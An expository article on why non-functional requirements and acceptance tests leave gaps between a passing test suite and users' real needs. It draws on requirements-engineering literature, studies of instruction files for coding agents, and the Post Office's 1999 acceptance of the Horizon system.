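# Non-functional requirements and acceptance tests as incomplete specifications

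## Requirements, acceptance tests and what a pass establishes

A software requirement is a statement of what a piece of software must do, or of how well and within what limits it must do it. People who commission software write requirements so that developers know what to build. They then use the results of acceptance tests to decide whether to accept the software as finished. An acceptance test can be carried out by a person working through a script of screens and buttons, but often it is a test suite, a collection of automated tests that a computer runs together.

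Requirements engineers, who study how people work out and write down what software is for, usually sort requirements into two classes. A functional requirement states what the software must do, such as which output follows from which input. A non-functional requirement, or quality requirement, states how well the software must do it or under what constraints, such as how fast or secure it must be, or how easy to change later. Both requirements and tests tend to be incomplete. A customer may never mention speed, and a tester may try the program on only a few records, so the software can pass its tests and still fail its users. This problem began in contracts with human programmers. It now also affects coding agents, which are AI systems that read, write and run code over many steps, because developers often give an agent a test suite and treat a pass as the end of the job.

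### What counts as non-functional

The usual checklist of qualities is an international standard, ISO/IEC 25010. Its current edition divides product quality into nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability (roughly, ease of use), reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety (Standards New Zealand, *ISO/IEC 25010:2023*, 2023). Safety is new since the 2011 edition (ISO, 2023). Most people would call all of these non-functional except functional suitability. Even functional suitability is not limited to written requirements, because its definition covers functions that meet "stated and implied needs" (arc42, *ISO/IEC 25010*).

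Glinz's 2007 paper *On Non-Functional Requirements* compared thirteen sources on the term "non-functional requirement" and found no consensus on its meaning, more than twenty years after it came into use. Two of the sources were IEEE standards that did not define it. One doctoral thesis defined non-functional requirements as "behavioral properties", nearly the opposite of what everyone else meant. Glinz thought this was probably a slip that nobody had caught.

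He sorted the trouble into three problems. The problem of definition is that the sources use words such as property, attribute, quality and constraint without agreeing on what they cover. They also disagree on whether a non-functional requirement must apply to the whole system or can apply to one function, and on whether project matters such as the schedule count. The problem of classification is that the sub-types differ from source to source and mix up separate questions, such as what a requirement is about and whether it is a hard condition or a matter of degree. The problem of representation is the most awkward for test writers, because the class of a requirement can depend on its wording.

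Glinz gives the example "The system shall prevent any unauthorized access to the customer data." This requirement is non-functional under every definition in his survey. It stays non-functional if an analyst quantifies it by requiring that an unauthorised person's chance of getting in be below one in 100,000. But if the analyst refines it into a rule that the database grants access only to users whom it has authorised by user name and password, it becomes a functional requirement, because it now states what the software does with an input, although its purpose has not changed.

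The three wordings also require different evidence. Glinz argues that the representation of a requirement, not its kind, determines how it can be verified. A tester can check the log-in rule in seconds by typing a wrong password. The version with a number requires measurement. Showing by trial, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 consecutive failed attempts, and the result holds only if real attackers behave like the tester. The original sentence is too indefinite to test directly. People are therefore tempted to replace the sentence they care about with one that is easy to test, even though the log-in rule covers much less than "any unauthorized access".

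Glinz's remedy is to classify a requirement by the concern that led somebody to state it. A concern about behaviour makes it a functional requirement, a concern about speed or volume makes it a performance requirement, and a concern about some other quality, such as security, makes it a quality requirement. Anything else that narrows the choice of solutions is a constraint. On this scheme the log-in rule remains a security requirement however one words it. Glinz considers the popular rule of thumb, "what" against "how", too coarse. He notes that if a particle physicist is asked what the data software for a detector must do, one of the first answers will be that it must cope with the data volume, which is a performance requirement. The two-class definition above is close to that rule of thumb and has the same weakness in borderline cases, but it is good enough for most cases if one goes by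 a requirement's purpose when the wording misleads.

People broadly agree to measure performance in time, volume, or volume per unit of time. For the other qualities, Glinz points out, stakeholders must first agree on what to measure.

### From a need to a tested condition

The word "requirement" has more than one meaning. The IEEE definition that Berry (2004) presents to his students in *Requirements Iceberg* has three parts: a condition that a user needs in order to solve a problem, a condition that a system must meet to satisfy a contract or similar document, and the written representation of a condition. A clerk may need a quick answer even if no contract mentions it. It is better to use separate names. A need is what the users or owners depend on; a stated requirement is what somebody has told the developer; a tested condition is what a test checks on the particular inputs it uses.

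The specification comes between the requirement and the program. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, describes it as a restricted form of requirement that gives the programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing more about its surroundings. (Usage varies. Many authors call the whole requirements document a specification, and some developers let the test suite serve as one.) Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, gives the example of a building whose owner requires that only authorised people get in. A computer cannot detect whether someone is authorised, so the specification is to unlock the door when someone enters a valid password, which the computer can detect. This meets the requirement only if authorised people remember their passwords and keep them to themselves. That may be true of an office, but in a care home where residents share passwords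 because they forget them, the same software could let the wrong people in while working exactly as specified.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave this relation its standard form in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997):

W, S ⊢ R

W stands for the assumptions about the world in which the software will run, S for the specification and R for the requirements. The sign ⊢ means that one can prove what is on its right from what is on its left. Zave and Jackson wrote K, for domain knowledge, instead of W. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary drawn from their paper, distinguishes these statements by grammatical mood. Statements in W are indicative, meaning they describe how the world is with or without the machine, while statements in R and S are optative, meaning they describe how somebody would like things to be.

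An example that Easterbrook takes from Jackson shows what can happen when W is wrong. An aircraft should be able to engage reverse thrust only while it is moving on the runway. The control software cannot sense the runway, but it can sense pulses from the turning wheels, so the specification enables reverse thrust if and only if the pulses are on. This provably meets the requirement if the pulses are on exactly when the wheels turn, and the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. In September 1993 a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway at Warsaw, the flight computer did not detect the touchdown, and the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The aircraft overran the runway and two people died. Easterbrook stresses that several factors played a part, and van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, says only that the accident might have resulted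 from the false assumption about the wheels. Either way, a test that fed wheel pulses to the software and checked its output would have passed.

Engineers can choose some of the assumptions in W. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, give the example of traffic lights that never show green in two crossing directions. To conclude that cars will not collide, one must also assume that drivers obey the lights, that cars work and that the power stays on. An engineer may keep the assumption about power where cuts are rare, but where they are common can change the specification to require a battery that keeps the lights flashing red in all directions. The choice depends on how likely the assumption is to fail and how serious the consequences would be. Writing assumptions down also lets analysts check them with the people responsible for the equipment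 (*Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering*, 2023).

Now add the tests. For a pass to support the claim that the software meets the need, four things have to hold:

1. The program satisfies S on the inputs and loads it will meet in use, and the tests are good evidence of that (verification).
2. W and S together entail R (verification).
3. W is true where the software will run (validation).
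4. R covers what the users and owners need (validation).

In Easterbrook's terms, verification means checking whether developers built the software as specified and whether the specification solves the stated problem, while validation means checking whether they stated the right problem. He observes that automated testing addresses only the first of these checks, and that even there complex software may have more combinations of conditions than anyone can try. The first check can be objective if the specification is precise enough, but validation cannot be, because two reasonable people may disagree about what the users need or how the world behaves.

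Zave and Jackson did address the fourth item. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes their conditions for finished requirements work, one of which is that the requirements in R together express "all the customer's desires". But this condition is checked informally, by showing R to the customer and getting the customer's agreement, so the proof in the middle is only as reliable as that agreement. The meaning of the terms is also open to dispute. *Four Dark Corners* has a dialogue, repeated in *A Never-Ending Story* (2025), in which one analyst writes a formula to assert that whoever enrols in a course is a student. A colleague objects that other people enrol too, and the first analyst replies that this is what "student" means. That reply makes the formula impossible to refute, but also much less informative about the college.

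Jackson used the word "requirements" for what others call functional requirements, and Jureta argues that non-functional requirements, or qualities, do not fit the formula as it stands. If three specifications each entail R, they are equally good under the formula. But a customer who wants speed wants the fastest of the three, or at least prefers a faster one to a slower one, and identifying it requires comparing the specifications. A limit such as "within ten seconds" partly solves this problem by turning speed into a condition that a program either meets or does not, which can then be included in R. Somebody still has to choose the limit, and *A Never-Ending Story* points out that stakeholders do not readily agree on what achieves a quality.

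### A program that passes all its functional tests

Suppose a firm with many branches orders a program to clean up its customer files. A clerk types a surname, or leaves the box empty to search the branch's whole file, and the program lists every pair of records that belong to the same customer. Two records are treated as belonging to the same customer if their names and postcodes match, ignoring capitals. The acceptance tests use a file of ten records with three duplicate pairs. The program finds all three and reports no others. It also returns the right records for the surnames Smith, Jones and Patel.

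The program compares every record with every other, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n records. The test uses ten records, so it needs 45 comparisons and, at ten million comparisons a second, takes less than five millionths of a second. The firm's largest branch has 100,000 customers, 10,000 times as many records, and the same code makes 4,999,950,000 comparisons for them, about 111 million times as many. That takes about 500 seconds, or more than eight minutes, while a clerk waits at the screen.

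The surname search has a different fault. The program pastes whatever the clerk types straight into the text of a database query. For branch 7 and the surname Smith, the condition reads `branch = 7 AND surname = 'Smith'`. The apostrophe in O'Brien ends the quotation early and breaks the query. With the input `x' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes `branch = 7 AND surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'`. Databases evaluate AND before OR, and '1' equals '1' for every record, so the query returns every customer of every branch. Programmers call this SQL injection. The standard defence is to send the typed text separately from the command, so that the database never treats it as part of the command. In the formula's terms, the developer assumed in W that people type only ordinary surnames, when S should have handled any input.

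Finally, the rule about names and postcodes appears in twelve places in the code, including the search, the import screen and the monthly report. All twelve copies currently behave the same way, so no test of current behaviour can distinguish them from a single shared copy. When the firm decides that a matching date of birth should count as well, a programmer has to find and change all twelve. If the programmer misses the one in the report, for example, the report and the search will identify different people as duplicates.

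### Four gaps between a pass and a need

A pass would show that a program served the need if every program that passed the tests also met the stated requirements, and every program that met those requirements also served the need. For the duplicate finder, these conditions fail in several ways, depending on what the firm wrote down and what it tested.

The twelve copies of the matching rule illustrate *a need never stated*. The firm needs to be able to change the rule cheaply, but no requirement mentions this. The developer can deliver everything in the contract and still leave the firm with the problem, and no number of tests for the stated requirements will help. How much it would help to state the need depends on the wording. "The code shall be maintainable" gives a tester little to check. A reviewer can confirm "The matching rule shall appear in one place only" by reading the code, though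 this covers only one of the ways in which code becomes hard to change.

If the contract contains Glinz's sentence about unauthorised access, the query is a different case, *a requirement stated but untested*. The firm said what it wanted, and the developer is in breach. But the test suite contains no hostile input, so passing it does not show whether the software meets the requirement. One extra test, with the input shown above, would expose this hole. Passing that test would not establish compliance, because the requirement covers "any" unauthorised access and other holes may need other inputs.

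Software can fail a speed requirement even when there is a test for it. Suppose the contract requires an answer within ten seconds for the largest branch, but the suite's timed test uses the ten-record file. This is *a weak test*: software can pass it while violating the requirement it is meant to check. It is more misleading than a missing test because anyone checking the list of requirements will see speed marked as tested. A larger test file can still miss the fault. With 10,000 records, a thousand times as many as in the original file, the program takes about five seconds and still passes. It first exceeds the limit at a little over 14,000 records. To write a test that catches the fault, somebody has to know the size of the real file, which can't be learned from the code.

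A test can also be *overstrict*, meaning that it rejects software which meets every stated requirement. Suppose a developer replaces the pairwise comparison with an index. The program now goes through the file once, groups records with the same name and postcode, and lists the pairs within each group. With few duplicates, 100,000 records take a fraction of a second. The new version finds the same pairs but lists them in a different order, so it fails the functional test, which compares the output line by line with a list saved from the old program. No requirement mentions order. The order may still matter to someone, perhaps a colleague who pastes the list into a spreadsheet each month. In that case the test protects a real need that nobody wrote down, but a developer who has only the requirements cannot tell whether such a need exists. A test can be weak and overstrict at once. If the ten-record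 test times the program and also compares the order of the pairs, the slow version passes and the fast version fails.

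## Which quality requirements get written down

Researchers can count the needs that people include in a requirements document and see which qualities appear often and which hardly at all, but they can't directly count the needs people leave out. They have made such counts for requirements specifications, which companies write for human developers, and for instruction files, which developers keep in a project's folder for a coding agent to read at the start of every session.

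### Specifications written for people

Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016), in *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, examined eleven specifications from five companies, for systems ranging from finance to railway control. The specifications' writers had labelled 346 of the 1,841 requirements (18.8 percent) as non-functional, as quality requirements or with the name of a particular quality. Even within the railway industry, the share ranged from 3 percent in one specification to 40 percent in another.

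Many of the 346 entries bundled several demands. The researchers kept 117 unchanged, used part of another 76 and split 97 more into 337 single requirements. They dropped the remaining 56 because they concerned the development process or were too vague to understand. That left 530 requirements to classify.

The researchers gave each requirement a quality label from ISO/IEC 9126, the predecessor of the ISO/IEC 25010 checklist, and then asked whether it described behaviour or representation. Behaviour is what the system does, either at its interface, where a user or another system can observe it, or internally, among its components and states. Representation is how people build or present the system. A requirement to program it in Java, for example, describes representation.

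Of the 530 requirements, 396 (74.7 percent) described behaviour. The researchers argue that the companies could have written ordinary system tests for the 273, just over half of the 530, that described behaviour at the interface. They also found that 117 of the 530 were functional requirements in the usual sense, mislabelled as non-functional. Since teams tend to test non-functional requirements less thoroughly, the researchers conclude that about one requirement in five is not properly analysed because of its label. They base this last step on other people's interviews, as they did not look at how anyone tested these eleven systems.

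The 75 percent figure is somewhat uncertain. In a trial run, independent raters agreed so little that the researchers revised the scheme and then worked as a pair to classify everything. The wording problem Glinz described also affected the classification. "The system shall authenticate the user" counted as behaviour at the interface, while a demand for an authentication component counted as internal architecture. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that quality requirements go untested because nobody could test them.

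Of the 530 requirements, 19.6 percent concerned security, 16.2 percent reliability, 12.8 percent usability and 10.9 percent efficiency, which includes speed. Maintainability came last, with 24 requirements, or 4.5 percent. One specification required the architecture and programming to "guarantee an easy and efficient maintainability", which is too vague to have helped the firm with twelve copies of its matching rule.

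The security figure also needs qualifying, because many of the security requirements pointed to a standard, such as a safety norm or a company style guide. Across all qualities, 68 requirements (13 percent) did so. Citing a standard is a short way to require a great deal, but it works only if the developer has the standard and knows how to apply it.

### What practitioners do with the two classes

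The same three researchers then surveyed people who work with requirements (Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández, 2016, *On the Distinction of Functional and Quality Requirements in Practice*). Nearly all of the 103 usable responses came from people with more than three years' experience of requirements. Twelve percent said their projects did not document quality requirements at all. Everyone who worked in a plan-driven way documented them, compared with 77 percent of those who worked in an agile way (building software in short rounds and revising the plan after each).

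Of the 91 respondents who documented quality requirements, 77 kept them apart from functional ones, with separate labels or sections. Testing was the activity that differed most between the two classes. One respondent said that test cases follow easily from a functional model or text, but that there is no method for deriving them from a quality requirement. Another said that specialists from outside the project team usually run the performance and load tests.

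When asked why they separate quality requirements from functional ones, respondents said that quality requirements differ in nature, apply across many functions, shape the architecture and need other methods of verification. Many cited company practice or a customer's request. Some found that separation led to more focused tests, while others said it left some qualities untested. The researchers could not show that teams that mix the two classes suffer the harms the others expect, and they concluded that practice is based more on expectation than on evidence. The survey can't settle the matter, however, because only 14 respondents mixed the classes and the researchers recruited through personal contacts, mailing lists and social networks.

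Earlier interview studies had similar findings. In a 2003 study, Borg and colleagues interviewed staff at two Swedish software organisations. According to a summary by Eckhardt and colleagues, quality requirements were hard to elicit because attention was on functions, and people described them vaguely and sometimes ignored them. Requirements with no measurable wording took a long time to test or could not be tested. Software architects told Ameller and colleagues that projects had mostly satisfied their non-functional requirements by the end, although the teams had validated only a few classes of them.

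### Instruction files written for coding agents

An instruction file serves a different purpose from a specification. It usually describes the project, lists the commands for building and testing it, and sets rules for every task the agent does there. A developer types the request for a particular change separately.

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 such files from 1,925 public projects. The files were written for three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot. To exclude toy projects, the researchers included only those that at least five GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked. They then drew a random sample of 332 files and sorted the contents into sixteen kinds of instruction. Two people independently labelled each file in the sample and agreed on about 80 percent of the labels, and a third person resolved the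 rest.

Of the files developers wrote to instruct the agent, 75.9 percent covered testing, 68.1 percent covered architecture, and 63.0 percent covered how to build and run the software. Far fewer covered security (14.8 percent), performance (14.5 percent), or the user interface and user experience (8.7 percent).

Jiang and Nam (2025) found such guidance more often in *Beyond the Prompt*, a study of 401 public projects with rule files for Cursor, a code editor built around AI. Of these projects, 34 percent had security guidance and 43 percent had performance guidance. These figures are higher partly because Jiang and Nam counted projects, which averaged nearly five rule files each, and labelled the files line by line, so one passing remark was enough for a project to count.

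Part of the gap may also come from the labelling, since Jiang and Nam used a language model for most of it, after checking the model against their own labels on 30 projects. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues tested a different model, GPT-5, on files that people had already labelled. It found almost all of the 49 files with security instructions, but people agreed with only 60 percent of its security labels. This implies that it marked about 80 files, or 24 percent of the sample, compared with the 15 percent that people marked. Looser labelling by a model could therefore explain a fair amount of the gap. Security guidance is also scarce in Jiang and Nam's data when measured by lines, at 2 percent of the total.

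Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, gathered 12,110 files in an older Cursor format. Most came from small projects, and 68.5 percent of the projects had a single contributor. The researchers coded 65 rule files by hand, a sample they call unrepresentative. Security made up 4.2 percent of the coded passages, including some that the researchers marked as risky, such as one that gave "banana" as the default key for signing log-in tokens. Some of the other security passages were little more than reminders to follow best practice.

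The table sets the figures side by side. The rows have different denominators, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

| Study | Percentage of | Security | Performance | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckhardt and colleagues | 530 requirements labelled non-functional | 19.6 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | 332 instruction files | 14.8 | 14.5 | 44.6 |
| Jiang and Nam | 401 projects | 34 | 43 | no single category |
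| Jiang and Nam | all lines of the rule files | 2 | 3 | no single category |
| Sun and colleagues | coded passages in 65 rule files | 4.2 | within code quality | 14.4 |

Maintainability was the rarest quality in the specifications, but it appears much more often than security or performance in the instruction files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues categorized. Their category is broad, covering readability and finding bugs as well as later changes, but a plausible reason for the reversal is that different people write the two kinds of document. The developer who writes an instruction file will soon have to work with the agent's code, while a customer who commissions a system may never see its code.

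Developers may care about a quality even if they have not written an instruction for it. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues point out that a team may handle security through code review or automatic scanners, or add instructions later. A developer may also mention security when asking for a particular change, which a study of standing instructions would miss.

### Why needs go unstated

People rarely ask for qualities that seem obvious to them. Noriaki Kano, a Japanese researcher on product quality, called these "must-be" qualities. Customers hardly notice them when they are present and are angry when they are missing. A respondent in the survey by Eckhardt and colleagues said that developers consider some quality requirements, such as security, performance and reliability, as "common sense background" even though nobody documents them clearly or tests them explicitly. Obviousness is only part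 of the explanation, though, because developers do write down some obvious advice for agents. Jiang and Nam found general programming advice in 65 percent of their projects, and remark that any experienced developer already knows much of it. The obvious advice that developers write down is more often about the structure of code than about security.

A need can also go unstated because the person who has it is absent when someone writes the document. Most of the evidence for this is indirect, such as the reversal over maintainability and the rarity of instructions about user experience in files that developers write for their own tools. Logging is a more direct case. Logs, the records a running program keeps of its activity, matter most to the people who have to find out why it failed. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Hassan (2026) studied 4,550 pull requests by agents in 81 projects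 and found that explicit instructions about logging were rare, at 4.7 percent. Humans made 72.5 percent of the later repairs to the agents' logging, without raising the problem in review. When people fix a fault without mentioning it, those who could write down the need don't learn of it.

Often people agree that a quality matters but cannot put a figure on it. *HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) gives the example of a system that must respond "quickly", which one reader takes to mean within two seconds and another takes to mean at once. Both can approve the requirement without discovering their disagreement until the software arrives. The paper defines a requirement's hidden assumptions as everything a competent architect would have to assume to implement it correctly that the requirement does not state. Its published dataset has 312 requirements in which annotators marked 847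 such assumptions, nearly three per requirement. The requirements were synthetic, so they are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in industry. A financial company's specification, one of those Eckhardt and colleagues read, got around the problem by setting a minimum percentage for availability and noting that this was the current value. The company was presumably asking for what it already had, which gives a tester a definite limit even if nobody knows whether the limit is right.

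Some qualities belong to no single feature. A team can assign the surname search to one developer, but speed and security depend on the search, the import screen and everything else. Haindl and Plösch (2022), in *Tailoring Stakeholder Interests to Task-Oriented Functional Requirements*, observe that when a quality requirement isn't tied to a function, developers can only treat it uniformly across all features, even though features may need different levels of it. This problem is worse when a team plans its work as a list of features. Jarzębowicz, in *A Qualitative Study on Non-Functional Requirements in Agile Software Development*, reports a common complaint that agile methods neglect non-functional requirements because they focus on delivering one feature after another. A respondent in the practitioner survey likewise said that teams plan functional requirements in detail but often leave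 work on quality unplanned.

Finally, a definite requirement may expose a trade-off. Stricter log-in rules protect customer data but slow down the clerks, so a contract that specifies both security and speed forces somebody to decide between them. *Quality Requirements in Industrial Practice* (2012), an interview study with eleven product managers and eleven project leaders at eleven companies, treats the balance among competing qualities as essential to a successful product. A survey respondent said that quality requirements, unlike functional ones, are negotiable if they prove technically out of reach. Both sides therefore have a reason to leave the wording loose, but neither source shows anyone doing so to avoid the argument. This explanation has the least evidence of the five, perhaps because people seldom admit to such avoidance in interviews.

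### When a short document is enough

One may reply that leaving requirements out is often sensible. Writing takes time, long documents go unread, and developers who have worked together for years do not need to be told to restrict access to the customer database. On this view, a short specification records only what the reader would not otherwise know, and the low counts reflect efficient communication.

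This is partly right, but it depends on the unstated need. An experienced developer would probably have protected the duplicate finder's search against hostile input without being asked, because that defence is standard in every firm. The same developer could not have guessed that the largest branch has 100,000 customers, because shared professional background does not supply facts about one organisation. Colleagues may know such facts from earlier projects, but a new contractor will not.

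The reply also concerns only how the software is built. Even if every developer on a team has security in mind, whoever writes the acceptance tests works from the stated requirements, so the tests will not cover security if nobody wrote it down. The decision to accept the software then depends on trust in the developers. That trust may be reasonable with a team one knows well, but the test results provide no evidence for it.

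When the reader is an agent, a team has to write down local facts that it could once leave unwritten. As Jiang and Nam note, language models do not by default remember earlier sessions. A human newcomer picks up a project's habits over months of conversation and correction, but an agent has to get them from the files, the code and the current request each time.

It is harder to say whether general knowledge, such as standard security practice, needs to be written down. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues argue that senior developers may apply secure practices without being told, whereas agents rely heavily on explicit context and may otherwise produce working code that is open to attacks such as SQL injection. They recommend standing instructions such as "All database interactions must use parameterized queries". They did not test this claim, and it is not obviously true, because models are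 trained on large amounts of programming text in which the standard advice appears many times. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model follows that advice unprompted and whether asking makes a difference.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers revise most instruction files, usually with small additions a day or more apart. They think that developers add rules as they meet new needs in their work. If so, developers probably tend to write down the needs whose neglect shows up quickly. A wrong build command causes trouble the same day, while a query that is too slow for the largest branch may cause none until that branch starts using the program.

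This does not mean that developers should write down everything they can think of. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on three Python projects, ordinary instruction files produced no measurable gain in correctness, although the experiment could have missed a gain of up to 10 or 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the instructions did reduce wasted runs of the full test suite. The experiment measured correctness only by whether tests passed, so it could not have detected an instruction that made the code easier to change without affecting any test.

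Agents follow some instructions better than others. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that after two projects introduced a rule about indenting code by four spaces, the share of agent-written lines that broke it fell from 61 percent to 11 percent in one project and from 20 percent to 8 percent in the other. Two projects are too few to show that the rule caused the drop. Agents did much worse on logging, where Hassan found that they failed to comply with 67 percent of constructive requests. A program can check the indentation of every line, but deciding which events will matter to someone investigating a failure takes judgement. Hassan suggests that consistent logging may require automatic checks that enforce the rule whether or not the agent follows the instruction.

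## The acceptance of the Post Office's Horizon system in 1999

A customer can accept software despite knowing that it fails a stated quality requirement, as the Post Office did in September 1999 with Horizon, the computer system for its branches. The acceptance criteria required complete and accurate data, but a live trial had shown that some branch accounts did not match the transactions behind them.

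Horizon recorded what customers bought or paid for at the counter, including services that branches provided for banks, the National Lottery and government departments. It also produced each branch's accounts of cash and stock. Subpostmasters, who run most branches as their own businesses, used it to draw up a weekly cash account, and the Post Office could ask them to make good a shortfall. ICL Pathway, part of a company that is now Fujitsu, built the system for Post Office Counters Ltd and, at first, the Department of Social Security, which wanted to pay benefits through the branches with a card. After the card project ended, a live trial began in late May 1999, and on 28 July the Post Office and Pathway signed a new contract, the Codified Agreement.

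Much of this chronology comes from the submissions that Post Office Limited, as the buyer is now called, made to the public inquiry into Horizon in December 2022. The company had reason to blame Fujitsu, but it cites letters, minutes and contracts from the time. The inquiry's findings on acceptance were still pending on 8 July 2026, when its chair, Williams (2026), wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he was some months from finishing the five volumes that will cover Horizon from its beginnings.

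### Criteria, incidents and severity ratings

The contract divided acceptance by subject, and each subject had a specification with numbered criteria. Criterion 828/1, the first under requirement 828, is in the security specification, *Security Acceptance Test* (Jones and Dicks, 1998). It required Pathway to maintain the "confidentiality, integrity, validity and completeness of data" through all storage, processing and transmission, including during failures and recovery. Pathway had to demonstrate this in an acceptance trial, a set of practical tests that followed prepared scripts. Other criteria needed only an acceptance review, in which people inspected documents, visited sites or watched presentations.

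A review could be a very weak test. One criterion in the same specification required Pathway to "minimise and control liabilities to itself and the AUTHORITIES" (the two public bodies buying the system). To pass, Pathway had to have appropriate policies and standards in place, which the reviewer checked by reading them. The Post Office's reviewers were sometimes more demanding. On a comment sheet in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Horizon Project* (2025), they refused to accept test results as proof that a reversion procedure worked and asked to see the relevant part of the design.

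When the Post Office saw a failure, it raised an acceptance incident, and in practice each side gave the incident its own severity rating. Under the Codified Agreement, a single high-severity fault blocked acceptance. Horizon could pass with up to 20 medium-severity faults if no more than ten fell under any one specification and the parties had a timetable for resolving them. Post Office Limited describes this as a lower threshold than the earlier contract's, under which any unresolved high or medium fault meant a failed test.

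Jeremy Folkes, who worked on assurance for the Post Office, told the inquiry that these rules gave Pathway a "massive incentive" to avoid high ratings. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry’s expert IT witness ‘troubled’ by his findings*, payments depended on reaching agreed levels of roll-out, which an unresolved incident could delay.

### Incident 376: accounts that did not match their transactions

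Each branch's transactions and the cash account that Horizon had calculated in the branch went to a Post Office system called Transaction Information Processing (TIP). The Post Office could add up the transactions and compare the result with the account. In July 1999 its TIP staff reported that the two did not always match. Some transactions that belonged to an account never reached TIP, and others reached TIP but were missing from the account.

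The Post Office wrote on an incident form that a subpostmaster "may be asked to bring to account an error" caused by a system failure (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Collection of Acceptance Incident Forms for various incidents*, 1999). It rated the incident high, but the reason it gave was that the fault would affect its own ability to produce an accurate cash account.

Dicks (1999), in *Acceptance Proposal for Acceptance Incident 376*, set out the causes on Pathway's behalf. The harvester, the program that collected transactions, was designed to skip incomplete records, and the counter software sometimes wrote records with a field missing. On one occasion the harvester started before servers recovering from a fault had finished copying data to each other. If a counter restarted at the wrong moment, it could fail to write a pointer that the harvester needed to find the cash account.

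The opposite error, in which the account omitted a sale that TIP had received, came from a routine change. Someone reclassified a voucher product from one sold at every branch to one sold at only some. This put an end date on the product in branches that had already sold it that week, and Horizon left those sales out of those branches' accounts. Dicks wrote that neither side's staff had realised the change would do this.

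Dicks cited criterion 831/1, which stated only that Pathway "shall support" the interface from the branches to TIP. It was a functional requirement and did not specify a permitted error rate. One could argue that Pathway supported the interface even if only 99 in 100 accounts were delivered correctly, so the two sides had to argue about severity.

Pathway changed its rating of the incident within days. Dicks signed a form on 9 August that rated it medium, and his colleague John Pope signed a version dated 11 August that rated it low. Post Office Limited calls the circumstances unexplained. By 24 August, Pathway's rating was medium again, while the Post Office's was high, according to a list attached to Austin (1999), *Continued Acceptance Incident monitoring*.

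Pathway argued for the low rating on the grounds that Horizon calculated the cash account correctly and that only an occasional transaction went missing on its way to TIP, in about 1 percent of branches a week. It said it had introduced a correction on 3 August, and agreed that 1 percent would have been "unsustainably high" across 20,000 branches. The true rate was probably higher, because Pathway had worked from the incidents the Post Office reported, and the Post Office had said it lacked the staff to check every difference. Anthony Oppenheim, Pathway's commercial and finance director, conceded to the inquiry in 2022 that the incident was a "show stopper" and that any rating other than high was indefensible.

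### A threshold chosen after the failure

The Post Office rated three incidents high (Incident 376, one about lock-ups and one about training), so Horizon did not achieve acceptance on 16 August. Four days later the parties amended the contract and began a second acceptance period, with workshops on the open incidents. Pathway proposed extra controls to reconcile each branch's account with the transactions sent to TIP, but these would not be in place until March 2000, which the Post Office found unacceptable. On 4 September Dicks offered 31 December 1999 instead, if the Post Office agreed to the design within two days. A simpler check that the lines of each cash account added up to its totals could start on 6 October.

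At the last workshop, on 17 September, the Post Office insisted that roll-out should not start until "data integrity can be assured". The parties then needed a number, but neither criterion 831/1 nor criterion 828/1 contained one. The table shows the rates at issue. The first two come from the incident form and the rest from Post Office Limited's submissions. The last column gives the equivalent for 20,000 branches, assuming that each rate is a share of weekly accounts and that every branch sends one account a week.

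| Date | Rate of error | What it was | Branches a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August 1999 | about 1% | Pathway's estimate from reported incidents | 200 |
| 11 August 1999 | 0.1% | Pathway's proposed level for closing the incident | 20 |
| 17 September 1999 | 1.5% for four weeks | Pathway's proposed condition for roll-out | 300 |
| 17 September 1999 | 0.6% for six weeks | the condition the Post Office obtained | 120 |
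| January 2000 | 0.06% | Pathway's reported result | 12 |

If the percentages measure the same thing, Pathway asked in September to go ahead with a higher rate of mismatched accounts than the one it had called unsustainable in August. The Post Office cut the proposed rate by more than half, but the agreed rate would still have allowed mismatches in more than a hundred branches every week.

On 24 September the parties signed the Second Supplemental Agreement. In the copy released by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), acceptance "shall be deemed to have been achieved" on that date. Pathway promised "reasonable endeavours" to resolve the three incidents, and the Post Office kept the right to postpone the next stage of roll-out, due in January 2000, if Pathway missed its targets. The Post Office suspended roll-out in late November, partly because of incident 376. After Pathway reported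 the rate of 0.06 percent, the Post Office agreed to continue, and roll-out resumed on 24 January.

Computer Weekly reports that the companies went ahead before Pathway had fixed the error, relying on processes and tools rather than new software. But the agreement did call for new software to detect mismatches, and Pathway delivered it in December. Post Office Limited acknowledges that this software would not necessarily deal with the causes, especially of errors that arose in a branch.

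The condition for closing incident 376 had the same limit. The Post Office was to make its own weekly comparison and close the incident after four consecutive weeks without finding a discrepancy that Pathway's control had missed. The incident could therefore be closed while accounts were still wrong, as long as the control had detected every discrepancy. Both checks also compared one copy of the data with another. If a counter recorded the wrong amount and sent it on unchanged, the copies would agree, and the subpostmaster would have a shortfall that neither check could detect.

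### Cipione's evidence on data integrity

Charles Cipione, a consultant appointed as the inquiry's IT expert, singled out incident 376 when he gave evidence in November 2022. He explained that all the information for the Post Office's accounts came from Horizon, although it was not the official accounting system. Integrity was therefore "probably the most important feature that the Horizon system should deliver", he said, and without it "the system is not performing its proper function". He was troubled that integrity was still an issue when roll-out went ahead.

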